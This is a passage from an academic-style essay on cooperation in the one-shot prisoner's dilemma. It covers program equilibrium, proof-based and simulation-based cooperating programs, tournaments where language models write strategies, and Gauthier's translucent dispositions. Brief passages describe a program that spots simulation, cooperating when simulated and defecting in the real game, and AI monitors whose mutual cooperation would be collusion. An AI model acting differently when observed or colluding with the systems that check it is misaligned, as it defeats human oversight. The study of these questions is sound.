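It is unclear how two real players should apply this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma raises the questions of how they would decide which level to play on and which of them would be the imitator. The number of rules also grows very quickly with each level. Soldier 1 has 16 to choose from in the game above, and one level higher Soldier 2 would have 65,536.

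### Danielson's players

Peter Danielson asked how to design a player that would do well against a wide range of opponents, rather than how someone in a prisoner's dilemma should choose. His players are computer programs, which other programs can read and run. Using programs also removes the worry that a player might form a conditional intention and then ignore it, since a program has no later chance to reconsider.

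Circularity remains a practical problem. If an imitator runs an opposer to predict its move, the opposer runs the imitator for the same reason, and neither may ever decide. A good program has to finish running against many different opponents, including a copy of itself.

Danielson's favourite program, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates with players who would return cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection, and defects against everyone else. This is essentially the rule that Soldier 1 follows in the table. A literal version might never finish running against its own copy, so Danielson wrote an approximation that does.

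The reciprocal cooperator gets 2 against its copy and 1 against an unconditional defector. Against an unconditional cooperator it defects and gets 3, because that player would cooperate whatever it did and so fails its test. Danielson also wrote a version of Gauthier's constrained maximization, the subject of the next section, which cooperates with unconditional cooperators and gets only 2 from them. The reciprocal cooperator scores better only by exploiting the players least inclined to harm anyone. The size of this advantage depends on how many such players there are, and there is no obvious list of opponents against which to compare the two designs.

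### Program equilibrium

Moshe Tennenholtz formalized the idea of competing programs in 2004. Each player submits a program, which receives the text of the other player's program as input and then cooperates or defects. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's stayed the same.

A program that cooperates with a cooperator follows a non-ideal rule, since it gets 2 where defecting would have brought 3. Its owner can't collect the extra point, because she has no further choice to make. If she had submitted a program that defects, the other program would have read a different text and might have defected too. Program equilibrium therefore describes what players could achieve, assuming that the binding works. Someone must still guarantee that the program on display is the one that runs. The cryptographic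 proofs and monitoring that Sun and colleagues describe are attempts to do this.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* that two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium. Neither player can gain by submitting a cleverer program, because the other program defects whatever it reads. The ability to read code makes cooperation possible but not inevitable, and researchers have found several ways to write programs that cooperate.

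### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's solution is a program that compares the other program's text with its own. It cooperates if the texts are identical and defects otherwise. Two copies get 2 each. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch. The program avoids circular reasoning because it never has to predict what the other program will do.

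Its weakness is that it compares the programs' text rather than their behaviour. If one player renames a variable or adds a blank line, her program works as before, but the texts no longer match and both programs defect. Two strangers who independently thought of the same solution would almost certainly write it differently, so they would need to agree on the exact text beforehand. That agreement is easy to keep, since each player does best to submit the agreed program if she expects the other to.

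### Cooperating when there is a proof

Mihály Bárász and colleagues proposed a less brittle method in 2014. Their program looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. In a later version by Andrew Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell, the program searches only for proofs up to a maximum length, so the search always ends.

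If the proof system is sound, it proves only true statements, so the program never cooperates with a defector and no opponent can score 3 against it. The program cooperates with unconditional cooperators if it can search long enough to find the fairly simple proof.

When the program meets its own copy, both cooperate. This result is less obvious, because each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which looks like an endless regress that ends in mutual defection. They cooperate because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

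Löb's theorem concerns statements of the form "if P is provable, then P is true". One might expect a sound proof system to be able to prove this about any P. Löb showed that it can do so only when it can also prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both copies cooperate. If P has a short enough proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes P true. Anyone can see this much from the code, and the proof system can establish it too. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove P. The programs find that proof and cooperate. (Limiting the length of the search complicates the argument, but it still works if the limit is large enough.)

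The theorem has a short proof, which uses a sentence L defined as "if L is provable, then P is true". Suppose that L is provable. The system can then prove both L and the fact that L is provable, and from these it can prove P. We already have "if P is provable, then P is true", so P is true. This shows that if L is provable, then P is true, which is L itself, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and P follows.

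The same argument works for defection. Suppose a program cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other, even though it sounds friendlier than the program of Critch and colleagues. If the copies found a proof that both defect, both would defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Duclaux and colleagues worked out what happens when the program that defects by default meets the one that cooperates by default, a question Critch and colleagues had left open. Each program is the other with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped. Swapping the two words in a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so whenever one program's proof search succeeds, the other's does too. The programs must therefore take opposite actions. Since no opponent can exploit the program that defects by default, that program must defect, and the one that cooperates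 by default gets 0.

A program that relies on proof search can also fail to recognize that another program will cooperate. Suppose the other program cooperates only because its own search for some proof has failed. To predict this, the first program must prove that no such proof exists, and that may take a longer proof than it can search for. Duclaux and colleagues found pairs of programs whose behaviour depends on an unsolved problem about how long such proofs have to be. In one pair, the second program will certainly cooperate, but nobody knows whether the first can find the proof it needs or will defect without it.

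Running these programs would take far too long to be practical, even though a limited search must end eventually, so Duclaux and colleagues proved what the programs would do without running them. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, considers it hopeless to verify an arbitrary program written by an opponent who has an interest in deceiving the reader. That seems right for now, though a player who wanted others to trust her could write a program that was easy to analyse.

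### Simulating the other player

A program could also predict the other's move by running it. If both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither program finishes. Caspar Oesterheld published a solution in 2019 that uses randomness. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability e. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result.

When two copies of Oesterheld's program meet, each simulation may start another, but each has probability e of ending the chain by cooperating, so the chain ends after 1/e decisions on average. The last simulation cooperates and each program above it copies that move, so both players always cooperate. Random stopping also gives a definite result against a program that simulates Oesterheld's and does the opposite. A program that always copied its opponent would have no consistent move in that case,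 but if e is 0.1, Oesterheld's cooperates about 53 per cent of the time.

To see when two copies are in equilibrium, suppose one player replaces hers with a program that defects with probability q. Oesterheld's program then defects only if it runs a simulation, which has probability 1 − e, and the simulated program defects, which has probability q. It therefore cooperates with probability 1 − (1 − e)q. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player gets 2 if the other cooperates, plus 1 if she herself defects. Her expected payoff is

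2(1 − (1 − e)q) + q = 2 − (1 − 2e)q.

If e is less than one half, any defection lowers her payoff below 2. For example, when e is 0.1, a player who always defects gets 1.2 on average. If e is exactly one half, defecting makes no difference to her payoff. If e is more than one half, she gains by defecting, because the other program so often cooperates without checking. The copies are therefore in equilibrium when e is at most one half.

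A smaller e makes defecting less attractive but requires more computation. When e is 0.01, a chain of simulations has 100 steps on average. Oesterheld's program is slightly exploitable, unlike one that requires a proof. Against an unconditional defector it gets 1 − e on average, because it cooperates immediately with probability e and then gets nothing.

The method fails if a program can tell when another program is simulating it, perhaps from clues in the machine it is running on. It could then cooperate in the simulation, defect in the real game, and get 3 every time. Glass describes a 2025 paper by Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer that extends the method to three or more players. They found that the method cannot achieve everything program equilibrium allows unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

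### The commitment folk theorem

In 2010 Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet proved a general theorem about what two players can achieve with conditional commitments. It covers any device that makes one player's action depend on the other's device, whether or not the device is a computer program. They specify the devices so that every pair produces a definite outcome, which avoids the circularity that arises when two devices each copy the other. Each player remains free to play without committing.

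According to the theorem, suitable devices can support any pair of average payoffs that satisfies two conditions. The players must be able to reach those payoffs through some mixture of the game's outcomes, and each must get at least as much as she could guarantee herself whatever the other did. (Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems, after a similar one about repeated games that was common knowledge before anyone published it.)

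In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can guarantee a payoff of 1 by defecting. The devices can therefore support mutual cooperation, with 2 each, mutual defection, with 1 each, and some very lopsided deals. For example, the players could toss a coin and both cooperate on heads, while on tails Soldier 1 defects and Soldier 2 cooperates. Soldier 1 gets 2.5 on average and Soldier 2 gets 1, which is no more than he would have had without any commitment. If each soldier's device defects whenever the other's is not set to follow this deal, neither soldier can gain by refusing it.

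The theorem shows that conditional commitments can make cooperation stable, but not how players would arrive at it. With so many equilibria, each player has to guess which one the other has in mind, and each may prefer the deal that favours her. A later section discusses the bargaining problem that such incompatible demands create. Bastianello and Ismail prove a narrower theorem for two players who do not randomise. In the prisoner's dilemma, it rules out the lopsided deals but still allows both mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

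### Programs written by people and by language models

In 2013 Alex Mennen ran a tournament on the website LessWrong in which people submitted programs that could read each other's code. According to Glass, analysing other programs worked so badly that the top three entries ignored their opponents' code and played at random. The organisers of a follow-up tournament in 2014 gave programs a safe built-in way to simulate their opponents, so that entrants would not have to write their own.

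Language models can read and write code much more flexibly. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each program, a model had to predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. To make sure the models weren't just recognising famous strategies, the researchers removed comments and, in the hardest version, replaced all names with meaningless strings. Even in that version, the best model, o4-mini, was right 84 per cent of the time. Models did worse on programs that used randomness.

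This is encouraging, but a player who relied on such a prediction would mispredict one program in six. The test also doesn't show whether a model can tell a program that punishes defection from one that tolerates it, a distinction Danielson's reciprocal cooperator must make.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi K2 write programs for two players. Each program played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma and could read its opponent's code. The model then saw the opposing program and the results, and wrote a new program for the next ten rounds. They repeated this ten times. They told some players to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

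The programs used their opponents' code most at the start. After that they relied mainly on their opponents' past moves and became simpler, often settling on some version of tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Players instructed to deceive tried to exploit their opponents more, but gained only moderately from those instructed to cooperate. In a simulation where successful types became more common, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix.

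The researchers also used the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 for taking a coin of her own colour, but loses 2 if her opponent does. In this game the programs generally became more complicated over time, and the plain payoff maximisers drove out the other two types.

Each program played ten rounds against the same opponent, so tit for tat could sustain cooperation without the programs reading each other's code. The study is therefore better evidence about reciprocity than about commitment in a single encounter. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report that in an earlier study by Hutter, from 2020, agents that learned by trial and error did not settle on cooperation, even though they could see each other's strategies.

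### Strategies written in prose

Glass has players submit short documents in ordinary English instead of code. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum of money equally with the other or takes all of it. A language model reads both documents and determines what the dictator's strategy requires. Each pair plays twice, swapping roles.

Over the two rounds this is a prisoner's dilemma. With the sum and utility measure Glass uses, a player gets about 7.55 by taking from someone who shares with her, 6.87 if both share, 4.11 if both take, and 3.43 if only she shares. A dictator who shares loses 0.68 and gives the other player 3.43, about five times as much, while a player who cooperates in the soldiers' game loses 1 and gives the other 2. Glass also tried other ratios and found that conditional cooperators came to dominate the population whenever sharing gave the other player more than the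 dictator lost, a range that includes the ratio in the soldiers' game.

Nine strategies took part in the main tournament. The winner, Mirror, shares if and only if the other player would share with it. Always sharing came eighth and always taking came last. When two Mirrors met, the interpreting model, Claude Opus 4.6, faced the old problem of two imitators, since both sharing and both taking would have fitted their rules. It chose sharing because reciprocal strategies such as tit for tat are cooperative in spirit. This is a sensible way to read the document, but it means that the outcome depended on the interpreter's preference for cooperation, because Mirror's rule alone did not determine it.

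Other interpreters might have read the strategies differently, so Glass repeated the decisions with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. Their decisions matched the original ones 97.5 and 96.3 per cent of the time, respectively. They differed only in hard cases, such as whether a strategy was too generous to defectors.

Those hard cases matter because the two runners-up treat unconditional cooperators in opposite ways. Cooperation coalition takes from them, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does, because their generosity helps defectors survive. Chivalry treats each player as that player would treat an unconditional cooperator, so it takes from Cooperation coalition. Cooperation coalition takes from Chivalry in return, because it classes Chivalry as another supporter of defectors. Although both strategies are designed to reward cooperation and punish defection, they fail to cooperate with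 each other.

Glass then simulated what happens when successful strategies spread. Under strong selection, about 80 per cent of 2,000 starting populations ended up with Mirror, Cooperation coalition and another conditional cooperator. The rest ended up with Mirror, Chivalry and others, including unconditional cooperators protected by Chivalry. Nearly everyone shared in both cases, so the population's history determined which norm survived but had little effect on how well its members did.

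Glass also offers a partial answer to the question the folk theorem leaves open. If everyone always takes, nobody gains by changing, so this is an equilibrium. But a player who thought that any of the nine strategies might turn up would do better with Cooperation coalition, which never does worse than always taking and sometimes does better. This advice depends heavily on which strategies are on the list, because for any strategy, somebody could write another that recognises it and singles it out for bad treatment.

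### When players can see only part of the program

In all these games, the players see everything and are bound by what they submit. People, companies and most software are harder to read. Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that get only partial information about each other. They are partly interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work, where mutual cooperation would amount to collusion.

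The first model assumed full information and included eight programs, among them unconditional cooperators and defectors and a program that defects unless it finds a proof. The payoffs were 3, 2, 0 and −1. The equilibria fell into three groups: full cooperation, partial cooperation and mutual defection. In simulations where successful programs became more common, every starting population reached full cooperation. The proof-seeking program made up at least one ninth of the population in every fully cooperative equilibrium.

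With partial information, each program receives a probability for each of the eight programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the total probability of those it would be willing to cooperate with reaches a threshold. Duclaux and colleagues varied this threshold, which they call caution, and how much of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity the information removed.

Cooperation appeared suddenly as the information improved. In one version, programs required a probability of 80 per cent to cooperate. When the information removed 47 per cent of the uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated population reached it. Programs that required only 50 per cent could cooperate once the information removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty, while programs that required certainty could cooperate only when it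 removed all of it.

These exact figures depend on the choice of eight programs, the measure of similarity between them, and an assumption about the unsolved problem of proof lengths. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still occurred when programs had a lot of information, but there was no longer a single threshold. The sharp jump may therefore be less general than the finding that more information helps.

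The kind of information matters as well as the amount. Duclaux and colleagues proved that if each player can always change what their program does without changing what the other player observes, the equilibrium outcomes are the same as in the original game, provided neither player chooses a program at random. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. A player might know who wrote the other program, how long it is and how it behaved in a hundred tests, but this will not support cooperation if the other player could have submitted a program that looks the same, passes the same tests and defects in the real game.

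## Becoming a trustworthy type, and being recognised as one

People can't show each other their source code, but they do form some idea of each other's characters. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argued that this can make cooperation rational even between people who care nothing for each other and will never meet again. He proposed that an agent should choose a disposition, a settled way of making decisions, instead of judging each act separately.

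### Two dispositions

Gauthier compared two types of agent. A straightforward maximizer always does what is best for herself, given what she expects others to do. A constrained maximizer does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs, even when defecting would be better for her. With everyone else she behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

Suppose Soldier 1 thinks that his comrade will stay with probability s. A straightforward maximizer flees whatever s is. A constrained maximizer compares the value of staying, 2s, with the 1 he would get if neither soldier constrained himself. He stays if 2s is greater than 1, that is, if he thinks his comrade is more likely than not to stay.

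The soldiers need not have made an actual agreement. Sugden explains in *On David Gauthier’s Theories of Coordination and Cooperation* that a constrained maximizer thinks of her act as her part of a joint strategy, a combination of actions with one for each player. If the players cannot talk, the relevant joint strategy is the one they would have agreed on if they could have bargained and signed binding contracts. In the soldiers' game that strategy is easy to identify, because the game treats them alike and the obvious bargain is for both to stay.

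If each soldier can see the other's disposition, choosing a disposition is itself a game. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives its payoffs:

| | Soldier 2 constrained | Soldier 2 straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 constrained** | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Soldier 1 straightforward** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Constraint never does worse here and sometimes does better. The numbers are the same as for the contract that binds only if both soldiers sign, but this time there is no lawyer to pay and no court to enforce anything. (The table assumes that two constrained maximizers who recognise each other will both stay. Their rule alone leaves this open, as it did for two imitators.)

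The table also leaves out unconditional cooperators, whom straightforward maximizers and Danielson's reciprocal cooperator exploit but constrained maximizers do not.

Gauthier considered an argument for the opposite conclusion, that straightforward maximizers never do worse than constrained ones. If the other soldier stays, a straightforward maximizer gets 3 and a constrained one gets 2. If the other soldier runs, both get 1. Sobel, in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes this argument and Gauthier's own as rival attempts to settle which type it is better to be when everyone's disposition is visible.

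The rival argument is wrong because it treats the other soldier's action as fixed. If Soldier 2 is a constrained maximizer and can tell which type Soldier 1 is, he stays if Soldier 1 is also a constrained maximizer and runs if Soldier 1 is a straightforward one. A straightforward maximizer therefore never gets the chance to exploit him for the payoff of 3.

A straightforward maximizer can thus end up worse off even though each of her acts is the best one open to her. As Darwall (1986) argues in *Rational Agent, Rational Act*, her disposition makes her ineligible as a partner in agreements that would have benefited her. Derek Parfit accepted this but denied that it makes the cooperative act itself rational. The next section covers this dispute.

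### When dispositions are only partly visible

Gauthier called real people translucent, meaning that others can detect their dispositions better than chance but not with certainty. He then worked out how reliable this detection has to be.

Let r be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p, and otherwise both defect. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward maximizer, she mistakes him for one of her own kind with probability q, and he exploits her.

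Everyone can count on the 1 that mutual defection pays. A constrained maximizer gains 1 more if she meets another of her kind and they recognise each other, which has probability rp. She loses 1 if a straightforward maximizer exploits her, which has probability (1 − r)q. Her expected payoff is therefore

1 + rp − (1 − r)q.

A straightforward maximizer gains 2 whenever he exploits someone. This has probability rq, so his expected payoff is

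1 + 2rq.

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger. Subtracting 1 from both and dividing by rq gives

p/q > 2 + (1 − r)/r.

Gauthier's own payoffs were 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. These are the soldiers' payoffs divided by three, so they lead to the same condition.

If half the population is constrained, p must be more than 3 times q. If only a fifth is constrained, p must be more than 6 times q, because a constrained maximizer then meets many more people who might exploit her than people she can cooperate with. As r approaches 1, the required ratio falls towards 2 but never reaches it, so even when almost everyone is constrained, constraint pays only if constrained maximizers are more than twice as likely to cooperate with each other as with someone who would exploit them.

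The 2 in the formula comes from the payoffs. With T, R, P and S for the four payoffs, as before, the condition is

p/q > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − r)/r) × (P − S)/(R − P).

Since T is always greater than R, the first term is greater than 1, so constraint is never advantageous if detection is no better than chance. But detection need not be very good if cooperation brings large gains and defecting adds little to them. If mutual cooperation were worth 2.8 to each soldier instead of 2, the required ratio at r = 0.5 would fall from 3 to about 1.7.

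Gauthier's calculation omits the possibility that one constrained maximizer recognises another and cooperates, while the other fails to recognise her and defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen, 1994) revises the argument to allow for this accidental exploitation.

With the soldiers' payoffs, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Suppose a constrained maximizer cooperates with her own kind with probability *a*, and with straightforward maximizers with probability *b*. When two constrained maximizers meet, each loses *a* on average by cooperating and gains 2*a* from the other, so each gets 1 + *a*. Against a straightforward maximizer, she gets 1 − *b* and he gets 1 + 2*b*. The correction therefore leaves the condition the same as before, with *a* in place of *p* and *b* in place of *q*.

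This version is easier to compare with evidence, because a and b describe how well one person judges another. The table shows how accurate people would have to be if they were equally good at identifying both types.

| Share of constrained maximizers | Required ratio | Required accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 92% |
| 20% | 6 | 86% |
| 50% | 3 | 75% |
| 80% | 2.25 | 69% |
| Nearly 100% | 2 | 67% |

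Someone who judges strangers correctly 60 per cent of the time does better than chance, but in this game she would be worse off as a constrained maximizer, however decent the people around her were.

She could cooperate only with people she felt sure were honest. This would lower b, but also a, since she would turn away some honest partners. It would help only if those people really were much more likely to be honest.

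Sugden points out that Gauthier showed only that constraint is better if people can read each other well enough and enough of them are constrained. Gauthier then speculated informally that both conditions hold among real people.

### A newcomer or a population of choosers?

In Gauthier's calculation, each agent takes everyone else's dispositions as given and works out which disposition would be best for her. Franssen objects that this suits only a single rational agent entering a population of simple rule-followers. When two rational agents meet, neither can treat the other's disposition as settled while choosing her own. According to Franssen, both will choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

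We can see the difference by treating the choice of disposition as a game between two such agents. Suppose p is 0.8 and q is 0.2.

| | Soldier 2 constrained | Soldier 2 straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| **Soldier 1 constrained** | 1.8, 1.8 | 0.8, 1.4 |
| **Soldier 1 straightforward** | 1.4, 0.8 | 1, 1 |

This is a stag hunt. If Soldier 2 is constrained, Soldier 1 gets 1.8 by being constrained and 1.4 by being straightforward. If Soldier 2 is straightforward, Soldier 1 gets 0.8 by being constrained and 1 by being straightforward. There are therefore two equilibria, one where both soldiers are constrained and one where both are straightforward. When dispositions were fully visible, constraint could not do worse than straightforwardness, but now even a small chance of being fooled makes constraint risky.

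The inequality still applies, but r now stands for Soldier 1's confidence that Soldier 2 will choose constraint. With these numbers he needs to be more than one third sure. He can't look this up the way a newcomer could look up the share of honest people in a town, because Soldier 2 is also trying to guess what Soldier 1 will do.

If detection is worse, the soldiers face a prisoner's dilemma again, this time over what kind of people to be. Suppose q is 0.5. With a constrained partner, Soldier 1 then gets 2 by being straightforward and 1.8 by being constrained, so being straightforward is better whatever Soldier 2 does.

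Gauthier accepted part of this. He wrote that in a "world of Fooles", where everyone else was a straightforward maximizer, being constrained would not be in a person's interest. Sugden reads him as giving practical advice that rests on three claims: in the world as it is, being constrained is normally in each person's interest; the more people are constrained, the more each of them gains from it; and everyone does better if all are constrained than if none are. Sugden compares this with Schelling's advice that people who have to meet without having arranged a place should go to the most obvious one. That advice is good if others tend to follow it, and it remains good when everyone knows about it.

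This seems a reasonable answer to Franssen if the aim is to advise people. A child growing up is rather like a newcomer among rule-followers, since most of the adults around her have already formed their characters. The answer is less satisfactory for ideally rational agents, to whom Gauthier wanted his argument to apply. Sugden thinks the argument is strained here because it combines a theory about perfect agents with guesses about how honest and readable actual people are.

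According to *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory* (Uzan-Milofsky, 2006), Gauthier had given up several key parts of his own book's theory by 1993, and he came to think that a theory of cooperation should start from the assurance game (also called the stag hunt) instead of the prisoner's dilemma.

### Why would a disposition be visible, or stay the same?

Ken Binmore called reasoning like Gauthier's the "transparent disposition fallacy". He asked why anyone should suppose that other people can see which disposition an agent has chosen, or that she can't change it once they have. If a soldier could convince his comrade that he was constrained and then become straightforward again, he would get 3. His comrade, knowing this, would learn nothing useful from looking at him.

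Binmore also argued that granting both assumptions changes the game. Players who can bind themselves in public before they act have more strategies than "stay" and "flee", so their cooperation doesn't show that it is rational to cooperate in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

Part of the dispute is about what payoffs mean. Many game theorists treat a player's payoffs as a description of what she would choose, which makes a rational player who picks a dominated act a contradiction in terms. Sugden thinks Gauthier can avoid this charge. He takes payoffs to measure what each player would prefer if she were choosing between the outcomes on her own. How she should act in a game is then a separate question, which a definition should not settle. Sugden also notes that Gauthier did not mean the choice of a disposition literally, but used it to express the requirement that a rational person's disposition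 should serve her interests.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Binmore's factual questions remain. In program equilibrium the answers are clear, because each player reads the program that the other will run. A person's face and manner are much weaker evidence, and she may be able to control them.

The translucency formula shows how much there is to gain from faking. Suppose r, the share of constrained maximizers in the population, is 0.8 and p is also 0.8. A straightforward maximizer who can fool one constrained maximizer in ten gets 1.16 on average. If he learns to fool four in ten, he gets 1.64. If all straightforward maximizers learn to do this, p is only twice q, and constrained maximizers no longer do better than straightforward ones, whatever the value of r. The gain from fooling people is proportional to r, so impostors have more reason to practise when more people are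 trustworthy.

Gauthier replied that constrained maximizers have an equally good reason to get better at spotting impostors, and that anyone who neglects this skill will not benefit from constraint. That is true, but it is no reason to expect constrained maximizers to stay ahead of impostors, and the critics were not persuaded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts like Gauthier's to reconcile morality and self-interest by revising the theory of rational choice have been less influential than those that appeal to guilt or social sanctions.

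A more modest idea is that people may notice a betrayal even if they can't read a person's general character. Capraro and Halpern (2016) use this to explain why people cooperate in experiments. Game theorists normally assume that if a player changes her mind, the other player's choice stays the same. Capraro and Halpern's players instead think the other player might notice the change. A player who decides to defect may look guilty, and Capraro and Halpern mention widened pupils, a sign of deception, and the small habits that give poker players away.

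Suppose a player expects her partner to cooperate, but thinks that if she switches to defecting he will notice with probability α and defect as well. Defecting is then worth 3(1 − α) + α, or 3 − 2α. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is better if α is more than one half. Fear of being caught is then enough to make her cooperate, without any special disposition to do so. This deterrent works only if her partner can see her making up her mind and still has time to respond.

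### Emotions that are hard to fake

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank proposed a reason why trustworthiness might be visible. On his account, people are trustworthy because of emotions, such as guilt and sympathy, that they do not choose and cannot easily switch off. The same emotions produce blushes, changes of voice and facial expressions that are partly involuntary. Some of these expressions use muscles that most people cannot move at will. A person without a conscience can say that she would feel terrible about cheating, but she may find it hard to look sincere.

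This answers both of Binmore's questions, at least in outline. Others can see the disposition because the emotion shows, and it lasts because people can't get rid of their conscience as soon as a partner has trusted them.

Commitment in Frank's theory also works differently from Gauthier's. A soldier who would feel guilty enough about deserting would rather stay at the pass if his comrade stays, so he doesn't have to act against his own preferences. Staying leaves him worse off only by a narrower measure, such as his chance of escaping unhurt. Gauthier wanted a reason for cooperation that would apply even to people without such feelings, and Frank's theory doesn't supply one.

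A conscience can still benefit a person materially if it wins her better partners. However, someone who tried to acquire one for this reason would have to end up really caring about honesty, because others notice the caring itself.

Honest people would always do better than cheats if emotions revealed trustworthiness perfectly and without any effort, because they would deal only with each other, while cheats would always do better if the signs were worthless. Frank argued that neither group always does better, because checking the signs takes effort, and he built a simple model of what would follow.

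Suppose the payoffs are the same as the soldiers' and people can choose their partners. A cooperator can give up 0.5 units of payoff to find out for certain who the other cooperators are and then pair up with one of them, which leaves her with 1.5. If she doesn't check, she pairs up with someone at random and gets 2h on average, where h is the share of cooperators in the population. She should therefore check when h is below three quarters and not when it is above.

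When cooperators are rarer than this, they check. Defectors are left to deal with each other and get 1, so cooperators become more common. Once cooperators pass three quarters, they stop checking. A defector then gets 1 + 2h, which is always more than a cooperator's 2h, so defectors become more common. The population settles at three quarters cooperators. Frank's own example used payoffs and a cost twice as large, with the same result. If checking costs only 0.1, the share of cooperators rises to 95 per cent.

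Under Gauthier's formula, if successful types spread, constrained maximizers take over once they are common enough and die out if they are too rare. In Frank's model, neither type can drive out the other, because trust makes people careless and their carelessness lets a minority of cheats survive. Frank's model seems closer to ordinary life, where most people are fairly honest and some are not.

Frank's model assumes that a check always reveals the truth, so we can learn little from it about skilled impostors. If some people without a conscience could produce all the right expressions, they would do better than anyone else and become more common, and the expressions would gradually lose their value. Frank's argument holds only if faking is difficult for most people most of the time, and experiments can test whether it is difficult enough.

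### Can people tell who will cooperate?

Frank tested his idea in a 1993 study with the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan. Their subjects met in groups of three and talked for up to half an hour, knowing they would then play a prisoner's dilemma once with each of the others. They were free to promise to cooperate. Each then chose in private and predicted what the other two would do.

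About 74 per cent of the choices were cooperative. Subjects' predictions of cooperation were right about 81 per cent of the time, and their predictions of defection were right about 57 per cent of the time, although only 26 per cent of choices were defections. Predictions this accurate would be very unlikely by chance, and Frank has cited them as evidence that people can recognise cooperators after a short conversation.

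The predictions look less impressive next to the base rate of cooperation, which was 74 per cent. Someone who knew nothing about the players could have been right that often by always predicting cooperation. The subjects' figures imply that they predicted cooperation in about 81 per cent of cases and were right about 76 per cent of the time overall. After half an hour of conversation, they were therefore two or three percentage points more accurate than this rule. They also had the important advantage of identifying some defectors, which the rule never does, but they identified only about four in ten.

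The same figures can be put into the translucency formula. Subjects predicted cooperation for about 89 per cent of those who cooperated and about 60 per cent of those who defected. If they had cooperated with exactly the people they expected to cooperate, a would have been 0.89 and b 0.60, a ratio of about 1.5. For constraint to be advantageous in the soldiers' game, the ratio must be more than 2 even when nearly everyone is constrained. Detection at this level was clearly better than chance, but it would not have made constraint advantageous.

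This comparison is rough because it treats everyone who cooperated as a constrained maximizer. A more suspicious person might also have achieved a better ratio by trusting only the people she was most confident about. The conclusion also depends on the payoffs. If mutual cooperation were worth 2.8, a ratio of 1.5 would be enough once about 60 per cent of the population was constrained, and in the experiment 74 per cent of choices were cooperative. Detection this good might therefore support cooperation where the temptation to cheat is small, but not in a game as harsh as the soldiers'.

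It is also unclear what the subjects were detecting. Three people who get on well may all decide to cooperate because of the conversation, and correctly expect each other to do so, even if none of them has a fixed disposition that the others could read. The subjects could also exchange promises, so some of the accuracy of their predictions may have come from what people said rather than from their faces.

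Most later studies have found that people can predict cooperation somewhat better than chance. Adam Sparks, Tyler Burleigh and Pat Barclay reported in 2016 that people's predictions after meeting face to face were accurate when the players knew in advance that a prisoner's dilemma would follow. This is a useful test because those players had a reason to hide their intentions and time to prepare.

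Michèle Belot, V. Bhaskar and Jeroen van de Ven (2012) showed observers recordings of a television show in which pairs of contestants played a version of the prisoner's dilemma for prize money. The observers, who had never met the contestants, estimated the probability that each would cooperate. Their estimates averaged only 7 percentage points higher for contestants who cooperated than for those who defected. The observers correctly expected women, and contestants who volunteered a promise, to cooperate more often, so even this small difference did not depend entirely on reading faces.

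Jan Verplaetse, Sven Vanneste and Johan Braeckman (2007) photographed people playing a prisoner's dilemma and asked others to judge from the pictures who had cooperated. The judges did better than chance with pictures taken at the moment of decision in the real game, but not with neutral portraits or pictures from a practice round. This fits better with Capraro and Halpern's idea that people may be able to see a betrayal than with Gauthier's idea that they can see a person's character. Reading a face at the moment of decision would not help a soldier who had to decide before his comrade did, or who could not see his comrade's face.

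Research on lying is even more discouraging. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies with more than 24,000 judges and found that people correctly told lies from truths 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Many of those studies involved trivial lies told by students with little to lose, so people may be easier to read when the stakes are high and they feel guilty. But according to the table above, accuracy must be at least 67 per cent.

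People can presumably judge old friends better than strangers they have known for half an hour. But old friends usually expect to meet again and have mutual acquaintances who would hear about a betrayal, so they have other reasons to cooperate. The soldiers at the pass would most need to judge each other's trustworthiness if they had met that morning, when their judgments would also be least accurate.

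## Can a rational agent keep a rule when breaking it pays?

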